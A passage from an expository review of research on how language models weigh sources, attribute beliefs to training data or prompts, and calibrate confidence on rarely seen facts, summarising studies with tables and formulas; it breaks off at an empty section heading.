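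The benefit of training with addresses also depended on the prompt. With five worked examples, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8% and the ordinary model 46.7%. With no examples, the scores were nearly the same, at 46.9% and 46.7%.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, offer an explanation based on artificial languages. They generated strings of symbols from 32 combinations of grammar rules and trained some models with labels showing which rules applied. A model that often gets a label has less need to learn to work out the grammar from the string itself. Given the first five symbols of an unlabelled string, models trained without labels completed it grammatically 81% of the time, and models trained with full labels never did. With 25 symbols, the figures were 82% and 83%. Source labels can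 therefore make a model worse at recognising a source from a short stretch of unlabelled text, which it has to do with most of what users type.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same setup, found that quality scores can help after all. The table shows each model's average score on nine benchmarks after 100 billion tokens, and how many tokens it needed to match ordinary training.

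| Label before each document | Average score | Tokens needed to match ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 100 billion |
| Full address | 47.7% | 60 billion |
| Quality score, 3 levels | 46.6% | no saving |
| Quality score, two digits (25 to 50) | 47.3% | 60 billion |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7% | no saving |
| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3% | 80 billion |

The two studies don't really conflict. The earlier one used whole-number quality scores, and the collection had already dropped pages scoring below 3, so every remaining page scored 3, 4 or 5. A model can learn very little about a page from such a score. A page's address is much more specific, and the two-digit scores restored some of the detail that rounding had removed.

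*Beyond URLs* concludes that labels help when they are fine-grained. The number of different labels can't be the only factor, since 576 combinations of topic and format gave no benefit while about 26 quality levels did. A finer version of the same information helped in both cases, but the study doesn't explain why some kinds of information need more detail. Using addresses and fine quality scores together gave no lasting gain over using neither. The differences are also small, at a point or less.

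Both studies show that information about a document's origin or quality can make learning more efficient. They did not test whether the model absorbed more claims from better pages, so they do not show that a model learns to discount bad sources.

### Useful sources and true ones

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, come closer to showing that a model can pick out the sources worth learning from. They trained models on invented biographies so they could calculate how much knowledge each model stored. One eighth of the training text described people who each appeared 100 times. The rest, which they call junk, described people drawn from a separate pool of 100 million, most of whom appeared once or not at all. With the junk included, the models stored up to 20 times less about the frequently mentioned people. When the researchers put a special token before each useful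 biography, without telling the models what it meant, the reduction shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

Allen-Zhu and Li infer that models can automatically detect which websites are rich in high-quality knowledge. But the junk in their experiment consisted of biographies of rarely mentioned people, which were as accurate as the others and differed only in that their facts were hardly ever repeated. The models learned to prioritise text whose contents recur, which describes both an encyclopedia and a network of sites that all repeat the same rumour.

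In Krasheninnikov's experiment, likewise, a tag was reliable if its definitions agreed with the answers elsewhere in the training data. In both cases, the model learned which text was useful for predicting other text. Some simple arithmetic shows when this amounts to learning which text is true. Suppose each question has two possible answers. Let a be the share of a source's claims that are true, and c the share of true claims in the rest of the text on that topic. If errors are independent, the source agrees with the rest of the text at a rate of

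ac + (1 − a)(1 − c) = (1 − c) + (2c − 1)a

Accuracy raises agreement only if c is above one half. The table compares a careful source that is right 95% of the time with a careless one that is right 20% of the time.

| True share of the other text | Careful source agrees | Careless source agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 32% | 62% |

In the last row, most of the text repeats a myth, and a model that learned from agreement would favour the careless source. (With only two answers, it could also exploit a source that is nearly always wrong by reversing its claims, but this stops working when there are many possible answers.)

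The situation is better than the last row suggests, because a source usually covers many topics. A model can learn to trust an encyclopedia on chemistry and geography, where most text is right, and extend that trust to a topic where most text is wrong. Source learning could correct a skew this way. The experiment with 95% reliable tags shows that this trust can override direct evidence. That is also a danger, because in that experiment the model absorbed the good source's mistakes.

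*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models extend trust from one source to another, as well as from one topic to another. No single source is right about everything, but truthful sources may share features, such as a formal style. A model could use these features to group such sources into a truthful persona, and then apply that persona to new topics.

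One test of this used Alpaca, an early open assistant, and questions from TruthfulQA. Before fine-tuning, Alpaca gave truthful answers to 39% of the held-out questions, according to an automatic judge. Fine-tuning on true answers to other, factually unrelated questions raised this to 74%, and fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia didn't help. Human judges saw the same pattern, with truthful answers rising from 32% to 58%. But on a separate set of misconceptions, truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Some of the improvement may have come from habits that suit TruthfulQA, where "no" is often the right answer.

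A second experiment used small models and arithmetic. Each operator had two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers randomly labeled one as true. Some simulated authors nearly always used the true meanings, and others nearly always used the false ones. The researchers then showed the models new authors using three operators and had them predict how those authors would use a fourth. The models predicted that an author would be truthful on the fourth operator if they had been truthful on the first three, and untruthful otherwise. When each original author was instead right about a different mix of operators, the predictions no longer followed this pattern.

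Since the researchers assigned "true" and "false" at random, swapping the two words would leave the training data unchanged. The model had learned to group certain authors together, but nothing in its data could show that one group was the truthful one. Joshi and colleagues point out that their evidence shows only that there are features a model can use to group truthful sources, and that these features might be superficial, in which case a well-written false article could share them.

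The arithmetic model represented both the true and the false answer internally, whichever author it was imitating. Probes recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, compared with under 50% for the answer to an unrelated operation. The model seems to have computed both answers and then output the one that matched the author. If larger models do this too, it may help explain why a single example in the prompt improved PaLM's answers about colour so much.

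Krestnikov compared random errors with a consistent false rule, and also tested problems that each had about 17 possible wrong answers, varying only the method for choosing which wrong answer appeared in the training text. When the model couldn't learn the rule behind the choice, it gave the correct answer about 5 percentage points more probability than that answer's share of the text. When it could learn the rule, it gave the correct answer about 7 points less than its share. A model can learn the pattern in a source's consistent errors, just as it can learn the pattern in an accurate source.

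Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly warn, based on their results, that conspiracy theories, common misunderstandings and widespread biases can support one another enough to look reliable. As a possible remedy, they suggest building a small unbiased dataset and training the model to treat it as a reliable source.

Learning perfectly which sources are accurate would not correct for reporting bias, because an accurate source can still be selective about what it reports. These experiments varied whether statements were true and how often they appeared, but none included a source that was accurate and selective. A model should believe each report from such a source while adjusting for what the source leaves out.

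### When the source is in the prompt

Fully trained models seem to judge real sources sensibly. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that the credibility that image-and-text models assign to eight news outlets correlates with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses news media. Those ratings are contested, so the correlation shows that the models agree with one professional standard, not that they are right. *The SMeL Test* (2025) inferred a ranking of sources from how models handled contradictory documents, and that ranking closely matched the researchers' own judgement. But the models struggled to ignore untrustworthy sources when answering simple questions.

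Language models also struggle when the prompt states how reliable a source is. Suppose a source hints at the answer to a four-option question and is right with probability r. If its errors are spread evenly over the other three options, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the hinted answer by 3r/(1 − r). At 25% reliability this factor is 1, so the hint should have no effect, and at 0% the model should rule out the hinted answer. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested a Gemma and a Qwen model, and both moved substantially towards the hint at both reliabilities. They moved further when the stated reliability was 1% than when it was 5%.

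The same gap appears when a model judges a claim for itself. *Beyond Belief* (2026) reports that models may act on information they explicitly say they distrust, and that making a claim less credible to a model doesn't necessarily stop the model from acting on it.

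## Can a model say where a belief came from?

A model can learn more from some sources than from others without keeping a record of which beliefs came from where. Suppose a model tells a user that terrorism is a leading cause of death, and the user asks where it got that idea. The user may want to know the specific document the model learned the claim from, or only the kind of source, such as news reports or mortality tables. If the prompt contained a document, the user may also want to know whether the answer is based on that document or on what the model learned in training. The kind of source matters most for correcting a skew, because news reports and mortality tables differ far more in which deaths they cover than two news articles do. Researchers have studied the other two questions more.

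### Why models invent citations

Pretraining does almost nothing to teach a model which document a fact came from. Web addresses are left out of the training text, so the model never has to produce one after reading a fact. If a thousand pages state the same fact, they all push the weights towards the same predictions, and distinguishing between the pages wouldn't improve those predictions. The training text does contain many references, so the model learns what they look like and can produce a plausible author, title and journal whether or not the work exists.

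*Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects figures from studies of chatbots in 2023 and 2024. One study found that 86% of references were invented, and another found rates of up to 91%. Among the real references, 24% to 46% were misattributed. Most systems that cite sources now cite documents they have retrieved, which helps a user check an answer but doesn't show where the model's own knowledge came from.

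### Training a model to name its documents

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained a model to cite the documents it had learned from. They generated 100,000 short documents, each combining facts about two to four invented people, and gave each document an identifier made from the first three letters of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They continued pretraining TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on all the documents with their identifiers. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions and cite an identifier, using only half of the documents. They tested it on the other half because a developer could never write citation exercises for every page of a web-scale corpus, so a model has to learn to cite documents it has seen only in pretraining.

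The model did poorly on the held-out half when the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document. An identifier at the end teaches the model to produce it after reading the whole document, but a question supplies only one fact. When the team repeated the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the held-out questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3% of those correct answers. That second figure was 39.8% with random eight-digit identifiers. Random guessing among so many documents would almost never succeed, so the model had learned to connect facts with documents. But the team allowed it to output only existing identifiers, so it could not invent one.

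Repeating the identifiers increased the amount of training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text. A variant with one identifier at the end of each document did less damage, but its answers were longer because the model recited the rest of the document before giving the identifier. Accuracy also depended on training on several copies of each document, each with its sentences in a different order.

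Every fact in this corpus appeared in exactly one document, so each had a single correct source. On the web, a common fact appears on thousands of pages, so a model doesn't learn it from any single page. Khalifa and colleagues suggest reducing the cost by labelling only sources that developers know to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. That would help users verify answers, but it would leave out the sources whose skews most need correcting.

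Huang and colleagues tried the idea on real text, using document titles as identifiers. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and a set of invented documents the models could not have seen. The simpler method put the title after each stretch of text. The other, which they call active indexing, added synthetic exercises. In some, the model had to give facts from a document when shown its title, and in others it had to answer a question and cite the titles that supported its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct citations for the 7-billion-parameter model and for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that saw only three examples of the task.

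| Source of the documents | Title after the text | Active indexing | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0% |
| Invented documents | 2.4% | 24.4% | not tested |

GPT-4.1 scored 93% for the accuracy of its answers about the scientific papers, but none of its citations were correct. The comparison with the Qwen models is somewhat unfair, because those models could choose only from real titles, and another language model had written titles for web pages that lacked good ones. Wikipedia articles are easier to cite because their titles are usually the names of the things they describe, so a model can often guess them.

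Active indexing needed 2.75 billion extra tokens for a corpus of 390 million, or about seven times the original text. Repeating the documents did not work as well. In an experiment with only the invented documents, extra repetition raised the model's accuracy at naming a document when given its full text from 27% to 75%, but its accuracy at naming the source of its own answer fell from 8% to 6%. With active indexing, the model scored 95% on the first task and 54% on the second.

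A correct citation may not identify where the model learned the fact. For Wikipedia and the web pages, Huang and colleagues counted a citation as correct if the document supported the claim. Qwen had probably already learned many of those facts from other pages during its original pretraining. The invented documents are a better test, since the model could not have learned their contents anywhere else.

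### The kind of source

Naming the kind of source should be easier than naming the document, because there are far fewer possible answers. Asking for the kind of source also makes sense for facts that appear on many pages, since a model could answer that it learned something mostly from news reports. A model would need roughly this information about its mix of sources to correct a skew. But neither experiment had models name the kind of source, and Huang and colleagues note that putting source labels before documents in pretraining, as Gao and colleagues did with web addresses, doesn't teach a model to cite.

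A model could also name the right source without remembering it. Most text about plane crashes is news, so a model asked where it learned about a particular crash could guess "news reports" from the topic alone. An accurate guess would be as useful as a memory for correcting a skew, but guessing from the topic would fail for beliefs with an unexpected origin, such as a medical claim that the model learned mainly from advertisements.

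### Memory or the document in the prompt

When the prompt contains a document, researchers can change the document and see whether the answer changes. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, gave six open models a question with retrieved passages, replaced a number in the passages (usually a date) with a false one, and asked again. A model that still gave the original number must have relied on memory. Among the claims the researchers could classify, this happened for 1.2% in the smallest model and 15.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. The rate depends on how implausible the false number is. For Qwen2.5 7B, it was 4.6% when they moved a date by a few years and 16.3% when they moved it by more than a century.

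The four larger models attached a citation to 89% to 100% of the claims that came from memory, about as often as to claims that came from the passages. The citations for remembered claims pointed to passages that no longer contained the number, and a standard automatic check of whether a passage supports a claim was no better than chance at detecting them. In about a quarter of cases, however, the largest Qwen model gave the number in the passage and, without being asked, added the one it remembered and objected that the source seemed wrong, which is a useful account of where each number came from.

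When the document and the model's memory agree, the answer alone can't show which one the model used. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with and without a passage in the prompt and measured how the internal activations differed. A simple classifier used the difference to predict whether the passage had been in the training data. It scored 0.71 to 0.95, depending on the model, where 0.5 is chance. The best methods based on the probability the model assigns to the passage scored 0.55 to 0.60.

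The main dataset has a serious weakness because the classifier may have learned to detect the age of a passage. The passages that counted as training data came from Wikipedia before March 2017, and the others from after February 2018. Matching the passages by topic changed the scores little, but the matched passages still differed in date. On another dataset, MIMIR, the signal fell to chance, at 0.48 to 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the different origins of MIMIR's two groups of passages. That explanation is weak, because different origins should normally make groups easier to tell apart, and the method scored 0.84 to 0.97 on a set of books that they also describe as split by origin. It is therefore unclear how much of the signal reflects memory. Yu and colleagues also stress that even a reliable version would show only that the model had seen a passage before, not that it was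 recalling the passage in a particular answer.

In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) studied what models do when a prompt conflicts with what they learned in training. Some prompts stated that "the grass is definitely purple", and others called the same claim an unverified rumour. Models followed the prompt much more often when it sounded authoritative. The researchers then used prompts with true claims to find a direction in the model's activations that distinguished high from low authority. In matched pairs of prompts with false claims, they swapped the values along this direction, giving the rumour the confident statement's value and vice versa.

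To measure the effect, let p(H) and p(L) be the rates at which the model follows high-authority and low-authority prompts, and let p(H\*) and p(L\*) be the rates after the exchange. The score is

gap closure = [(p(L\*) − p(L)) + (p(H) − p(H\*))] / [p(H) − p(L)]

The score adds the effects of both exchanges, so a complete reversal would score 200%. The score was 68% in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, and close to zero for random directions. On average, each exchange moved the model about 34% of the way to a complete reversal in Qwen, 28% in Llama and 15% in OLMo. The models therefore use this internal value when choosing a source, but it accounts for only part of the choice.

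### From a readable signal to a report

A researcher can read a signal from a model's activations with a separate program, such as a probe. For the model to report the same signal, its later computations would have to pick it up and turn it into words. Shih and colleagues found a case where even a much simpler use of a signal failed. In questions about states and countries, a direction learned from one set of facts identified authority almost perfectly in the other. But exchanging values along that direction at any single layer changed how often the model followed the prompt by at most four percentage points.

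Some signals also require a comparison that the model can't make while answering. The best detector that Abbas and colleagues tested compares the probabilities the model assigns with and without the passages. Measures taken only with the passages present were useless, but a model normally answers a question in a single run with the passages present. The detector also measures whether the model already knew a claim, not whether it used that knowledge in its answer. Qwen2.5 7B could produce 220 claims without any passages, yet it still followed the altered passage for 191 of them.

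In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) found that a single run can nevertheless leave a trace that the model reports. They gave four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters a one-sentence document and a simple question, such as what the capital of France is. After each model answered, they asked it whether the answer came from the document or its own knowledge. In nearly every condition, the models gave both the expected answer and the expected report at least 92% of the time.

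The team then altered the cache, which stores the results of processing earlier text and which the model uses as it continues. Removing or replacing the document's part of the cache after the answer never changed the report. Replacing the part for the question and answer with one from a run with a different document changed the report every time, even though the words stayed the same. The report therefore depended on something left over from producing the answer, not on rereading the document to work out a plausible source.

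It is less clear whether that trace records that the answer depended on the document or only that a relevant document was available. If the document states that Paris is the capital of France, the expected report is "context", even though the model would have answered "Paris" without it. Afendulev and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, directly tested whether models can report what their answers depended on. They gave models a question along with a user's suggested answer, asked them to name any information they had relied on, and then ran the question four more times without the suggestion. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it but rarely without it. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, where 0.50 is chance. Nine of them acknowledged only 1% to 31% of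 the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also said it had relied on 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on the models' own answers, changing only the final statement about sources so that it matched the result of the reruns. This raised the models' scores considerably, to between 0.85 and 0.90. Training on user suggestions alone made one model worse at crediting other information, such as the output of a tool, so the skill did not transfer automatically. The team doesn't claim that the models learned to introspect, since a model could learn to predict from the question and the suggestion whether its answer depended on the suggestion.

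A model's written reasoning isn't a reliable guide to where its belief came from. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) collected 71 cases in which a model followed a document under one instruction and rejected it under another. The reasoning given for these opposite answers was nearly as similar as the reasoning given for matching ones (similarity scores of 0.78 and 0.82), and often only the conclusion changed.

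### Checking a model's account from outside

Researchers can establish whether a model depended on its prompt by editing the prompt and running it again. Doing the same for training data takes much more computation, because removing a document would mean training the model again. The 2025 survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* treats training data as one of four places to look for an output's origin, along with the model, its internal structure and external data.

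If a developer publishes the training corpus, text tracing can search it for passages that match what the model wrote. This shows which documents could have taught a claim, but not which ones did. Influence functions address that by estimating how an answer would have changed if one document had counted slightly more in training. In simplified form,

influence ≈ ∇L(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(document)

Here L is the prediction error, ∇L is its gradient, and H describes how the error curves as the weights change. A positive value means that giving the document more weight in training would have made the answer more probable. This value resembles the gradient alignment that Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured, with a correction for curvature. For a large model, H is too big to calculate exactly, so the estimates use approximations.

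With such estimates for many answers, researchers could add up the influence of news, encyclopedias and forums on each one and compare the totals with what the model reports. The test would need to include beliefs with an unexpected origin, because a model could otherwise pass by guessing the source from the topic. Researchers would have more control with invented facts. They could train one copy of a model on a fact presented in a news report and another copy on the same fact in a technical manual, then ask both copies where they learned it.

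## Does a model know which topics it has seen too little of?

A model that can't trace a belief to its source could still allow for thin evidence by being less sure. It may have read ten thousand pages about Paris and three about a village in Chad, and if its confidence fell accordingly, users would know which answers to check. The usual test is calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Researchers often summarise it as expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

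ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero, but a badly calibrated one can too. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gives 85% confidence every time. On 900 questions about common topics it gets 792 right, or 88%. On 100 questions about rare topics it gets 58 right. Overall it gets 850 right, or 85%. Since every answer falls in the same bin, the measured error is zero, even though the model is 27 points overconfident on rare topics.

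Measuring the two groups separately gives an average error of 5.4 points. Half of that comes from the rare questions, which are only a tenth of the total. Another common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. If the model gave the right confidence for each group, its Brier score would improve only from 0.128 to 0.119. A third measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random correct answer got higher confidence than a random wrong one. The model in the example scores 0.5, the same as guessing, because its confidence never varies.

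### Rare facts in the training text

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and over 55% when there were 10,000. The team also trained a smaller model with and without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Removing the documents greatly reduced accuracy on questions that originally had many, so the documents probably caused the higher accuracy. Harder questions don't explain the gap, because people who could consult the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents.

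Adding text from other sources may not fill the gaps. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large collections and found that largely the same facts were rare in each, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, 14,000 questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure, as measured by Wikipedia page views. GPT-3 answered 35% of them correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. Two much smaller open models got 15% and 16% of those 4,000 right, so extra size had helped mainly with popular subjects. The researchers then used page views to decide when a model should look something up, which raised accuracy by up to 10%. An outsider can therefore predict fairly well from the question alone where a model will fail.

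In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had a 52-billion-parameter model answer each trivia question 30 times, then trained an extra output to predict how often the model would be right. On new trivia questions, the predictions were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. They carried over well to arithmetic (0.93) but not to programming (0.69) or story completion (0.61). The predictions also depended on what was in the prompt. For a question about which state had set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, the predicted chance of success rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers added a Wikipedia article about the one in Idaho.

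A predictor like this could do well just by learning which questions are hard for everyone. The team tested this with two models pretrained on different data. Model A's average prediction was 46% on questions that only A got right and 41% on questions that only B got right. Model B's averages on the same two sets were 41% and 48%. The predictions therefore reflected each model's own knowledge slightly, though this alone doesn't show that either model has privileged access to its internal state.

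### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow no pattern. Learning a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help anyone work out the next person's. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining leads to errors on such facts even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their argument extends Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). (To hallucinate, here, is to state a plausible falsehood.)

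By Alan Turing's estimate, the share of observations in a random sample that occur exactly once is roughly the chance that the next observation will be entirely new. So if 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus are about people whose birthday appears there only once, about 20% of future birthday questions will be about people whose birthday doesn't appear at all. A model that imitates the text will often give a date anyway, because such text contains dates, and with 365 to choose from it will nearly always be wrong. A model may perfectly remember every birthday it saw once and still make these errors, because they concern birthdays missing from the corpus.

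With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears only once, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays). With 100 million examples and s at 20%, the second and third terms subtract 0.5 and 1.5 points, so the model must make errors at least 18% of the time, less δ.

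The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration by comparing the probability the model gives its favoured responses with their probability in the training distribution. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because its answers don't match the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

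The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that test questions resemble those in training. Real text breaks these assumptions. Kalai and colleagues expect false sentences and varied wording to cause more errors. Patterns should reduce errors, since a person's name, for example, is a clue to their nationality. According to *Innovation* (2026), the 2023 version also covered a weaker assumption, under which some unseen statements could be more likely to be true than others, by up to a fixed factor.

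The model may still have a signal of what it hasn't learned. A base model that gives every date a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated, and anyone who reads those probabilities can see that it hasn't learned the right date. The model makes a false statement when it has to output a date.

Post-training can then weaken the signal. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and much less closely afterwards. Kalai and colleagues blame confident errors in large part on how benchmarks are graded. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives partial credit. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right averages 0.05 points, so guessing always beats abstaining. This matters most on rare topics, where a model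 would have the most reason to abstain.

One proposal is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual recall, also scores a wrong guess below an abstention. Ordinary scoring certainly rewards guessing, but the evidence that this caused real models to lose their calibration is indirect.

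Kadavath and colleagues found that flattening all of a model's probabilities by the same factor restored much of the calibration it had lost in post-training. That suggests post-training had mostly distorted the scale of the model's confidence and left the information intact. But a uniform adjustment can't help the model in the invented example, which needs to be less confident about rare topics and slightly more confident about common ones.

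### Recognising a name

A model needs some internal sign that a name is unfamiliar to decline a question about an obscure person. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many features, each active on relatively few inputs. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if the model got them all wrong.

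Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One feature for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and on "Turquoise Submarine", a made-up Beatles song. Such features were also active more often on songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff. The lack of text about these songs has a different cause, and it can also produce errors about recent dates.

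These features affect whether the model answers. The 2-billion-parameter chat model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names when the team strengthened the unknown-name feature, and far fewer when the team removed it. The model normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer when the team strengthened the known-name feature. The effects were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The team had found the features in the base model, so they seem to come from pretraining, and post-training seems to have taught the model to use them to decline questions.

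Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. As *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* summarises it, the model declines by default, and features for known names suppress that default. The model can hallucinate when this mechanism misfires. Suppose a model has seen a chemist's name in hundreds of author lists but has read nothing about her life. If someone asks where she grew up, the familiar name could be enough to suppress the refusal even though the model doesn't know the answer. A model can also get facts wrong about a familiar subject. In the follow-up work on Gemma, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic.

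A famous name can also draw a model towards the wrong answer. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), models were right 45% of the time when they chose an obscure name and 3% of the time when they chose a famous one, but their average confidence stayed between 54% and 59%. When the right option was "none of the above", models chose it 11% of the time and the most famous name 34% of the time. However, 3% is far below chance, so famous names must rarely have been correct in these questions, and the result is little evidence of how often fame misleads models in ordinary use.

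*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found the reverse in questions that asked models to choose between two scientists. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was more famous. For one GPT setting, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. The two results are compatible if fame makes a model more likely to choose a name but also means that its training data included enough about the person for the model to rule them out.

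### Obscure facts and current models

The strongest evidence on newer models comes from PopQA. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li et al., 2026) asked three models to answer its questions and state their confidence. Across all the questions, the expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 17 points for GPT-5 mini, 39 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 53 for Llama 3 8B. These are cheap or old models, well behind the best of late 2026.

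Stated confidence was still useful for choosing which answers to keep. The table compares three methods: asking plainly, keeping only the answers with the highest confidence, and using the team's prompt. That prompt asks the model to state its confidence and to be truthful and humble. It also says that a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. Each cell gives the share of questions answered, then the share of those answers that were wrong.

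| | Plain question | Most confident answers only | Prompt with points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97%, 53% wrong | 56%, 32% wrong | 56%, 36% wrong |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100%, 44% wrong | 71%, 33% wrong | 71%, 32% wrong |
| Llama 3 8B | 96%, 68% wrong | 45%, 57% wrong | 45%, 52% wrong |

The prompt reduced errors more on the rarest third of the subjects than on the most popular third. The models weren't really calculating expected points, though. Under the announced scoring, a model should answer only when it is more than 70% sure. If a wrong answer lost it 100 points, it should answer only when more than 99% sure, which would be hardly ever. But GPT-5 mini's behaviour depended far more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors.

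Models with the same knowledge can differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave acceptable descriptions of 38.8% of the subjects. Llama hallucinated on 30% and declined the rest, while Gemma hallucinated on 59% and almost never declined. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. Declining avoids errors but may withhold answers the models could have got right.

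In other tests, confidence hardly responds to rarity. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) asked models to recommend products and checked whether the products were in the catalogue. For users whose target item was among the least popular on Amazon, the share of recommended products that were in the catalogue fell from 52% to 28% for a Mistral model and from 50% to 40% for a Claude model, while average confidence barely changed. The ECE for these users was 59 points for the Mistral model and 35 for the Claude model. A survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), also reports that confidence doesn't fall in proportion to the rise in errors.

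This may not be specific to rare topics. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models are most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on the easiest ones, as in the invented example. Any model whose confidence varies less than its accuracy will show this pattern, whatever makes the questions hard.

### Stated confidence, sampling or probes?

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number, and with many closed models this is the only practical way. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the answer depends on how the question is worded. The number may also measure something other than knowledge. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which stated confidence was better at predicting whether a model would later stick with its answer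 or abstain than whether the answer was right. The calibrated probabilities of the answer's tokens did track correctness.

On obscure facts, however, token probabilities aren't clearly better than stated confidence. Zong and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on PopQA and found that token probabilities were closer to the true accuracy on average, but worse at picking out the right answers. When they kept the same number of answers by each measure, 60% of those selected by token probability were wrong, compared with 57% of those selected by stated confidence.

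Sampling means asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) estimates that this takes at least about ten times as much computation as a single answer. Sampling also fails when a model is consistently wrong. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined wrong answers to which models gave a probability of at least 95%. If that is the probability of the answer's first token, ten samples will all begin with the same wrong token at least about 60% of the time. The right answer was usually close behind the wrong one for common subjects, but for PopQA's obscure subjects its first token had a median rank of 42 in a Mistral model and 16 in a Qwen model. On such questions the model can't find the right answer among its next few choices, so it would do better to abstain.

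Probes can find signs of uncertainty that don't appear in a model's answer. They work best on questions like those they were trained on and often transfer poorly to others, as Kadavath and colleagues' predictor did. This is a particular problem for rare topics, which have few questions with known answers to train on. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* trains a model to state the score a probe gives it, so users see the internal signal.

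A probe is probably the best choice where labelled questions on the same kind of topic exist. Otherwise it is unclear which method is best, because none of these studies compares stated confidence, sampling and probes on the same questions, grouped by how often the topic appears in training text.

### Languages and regions

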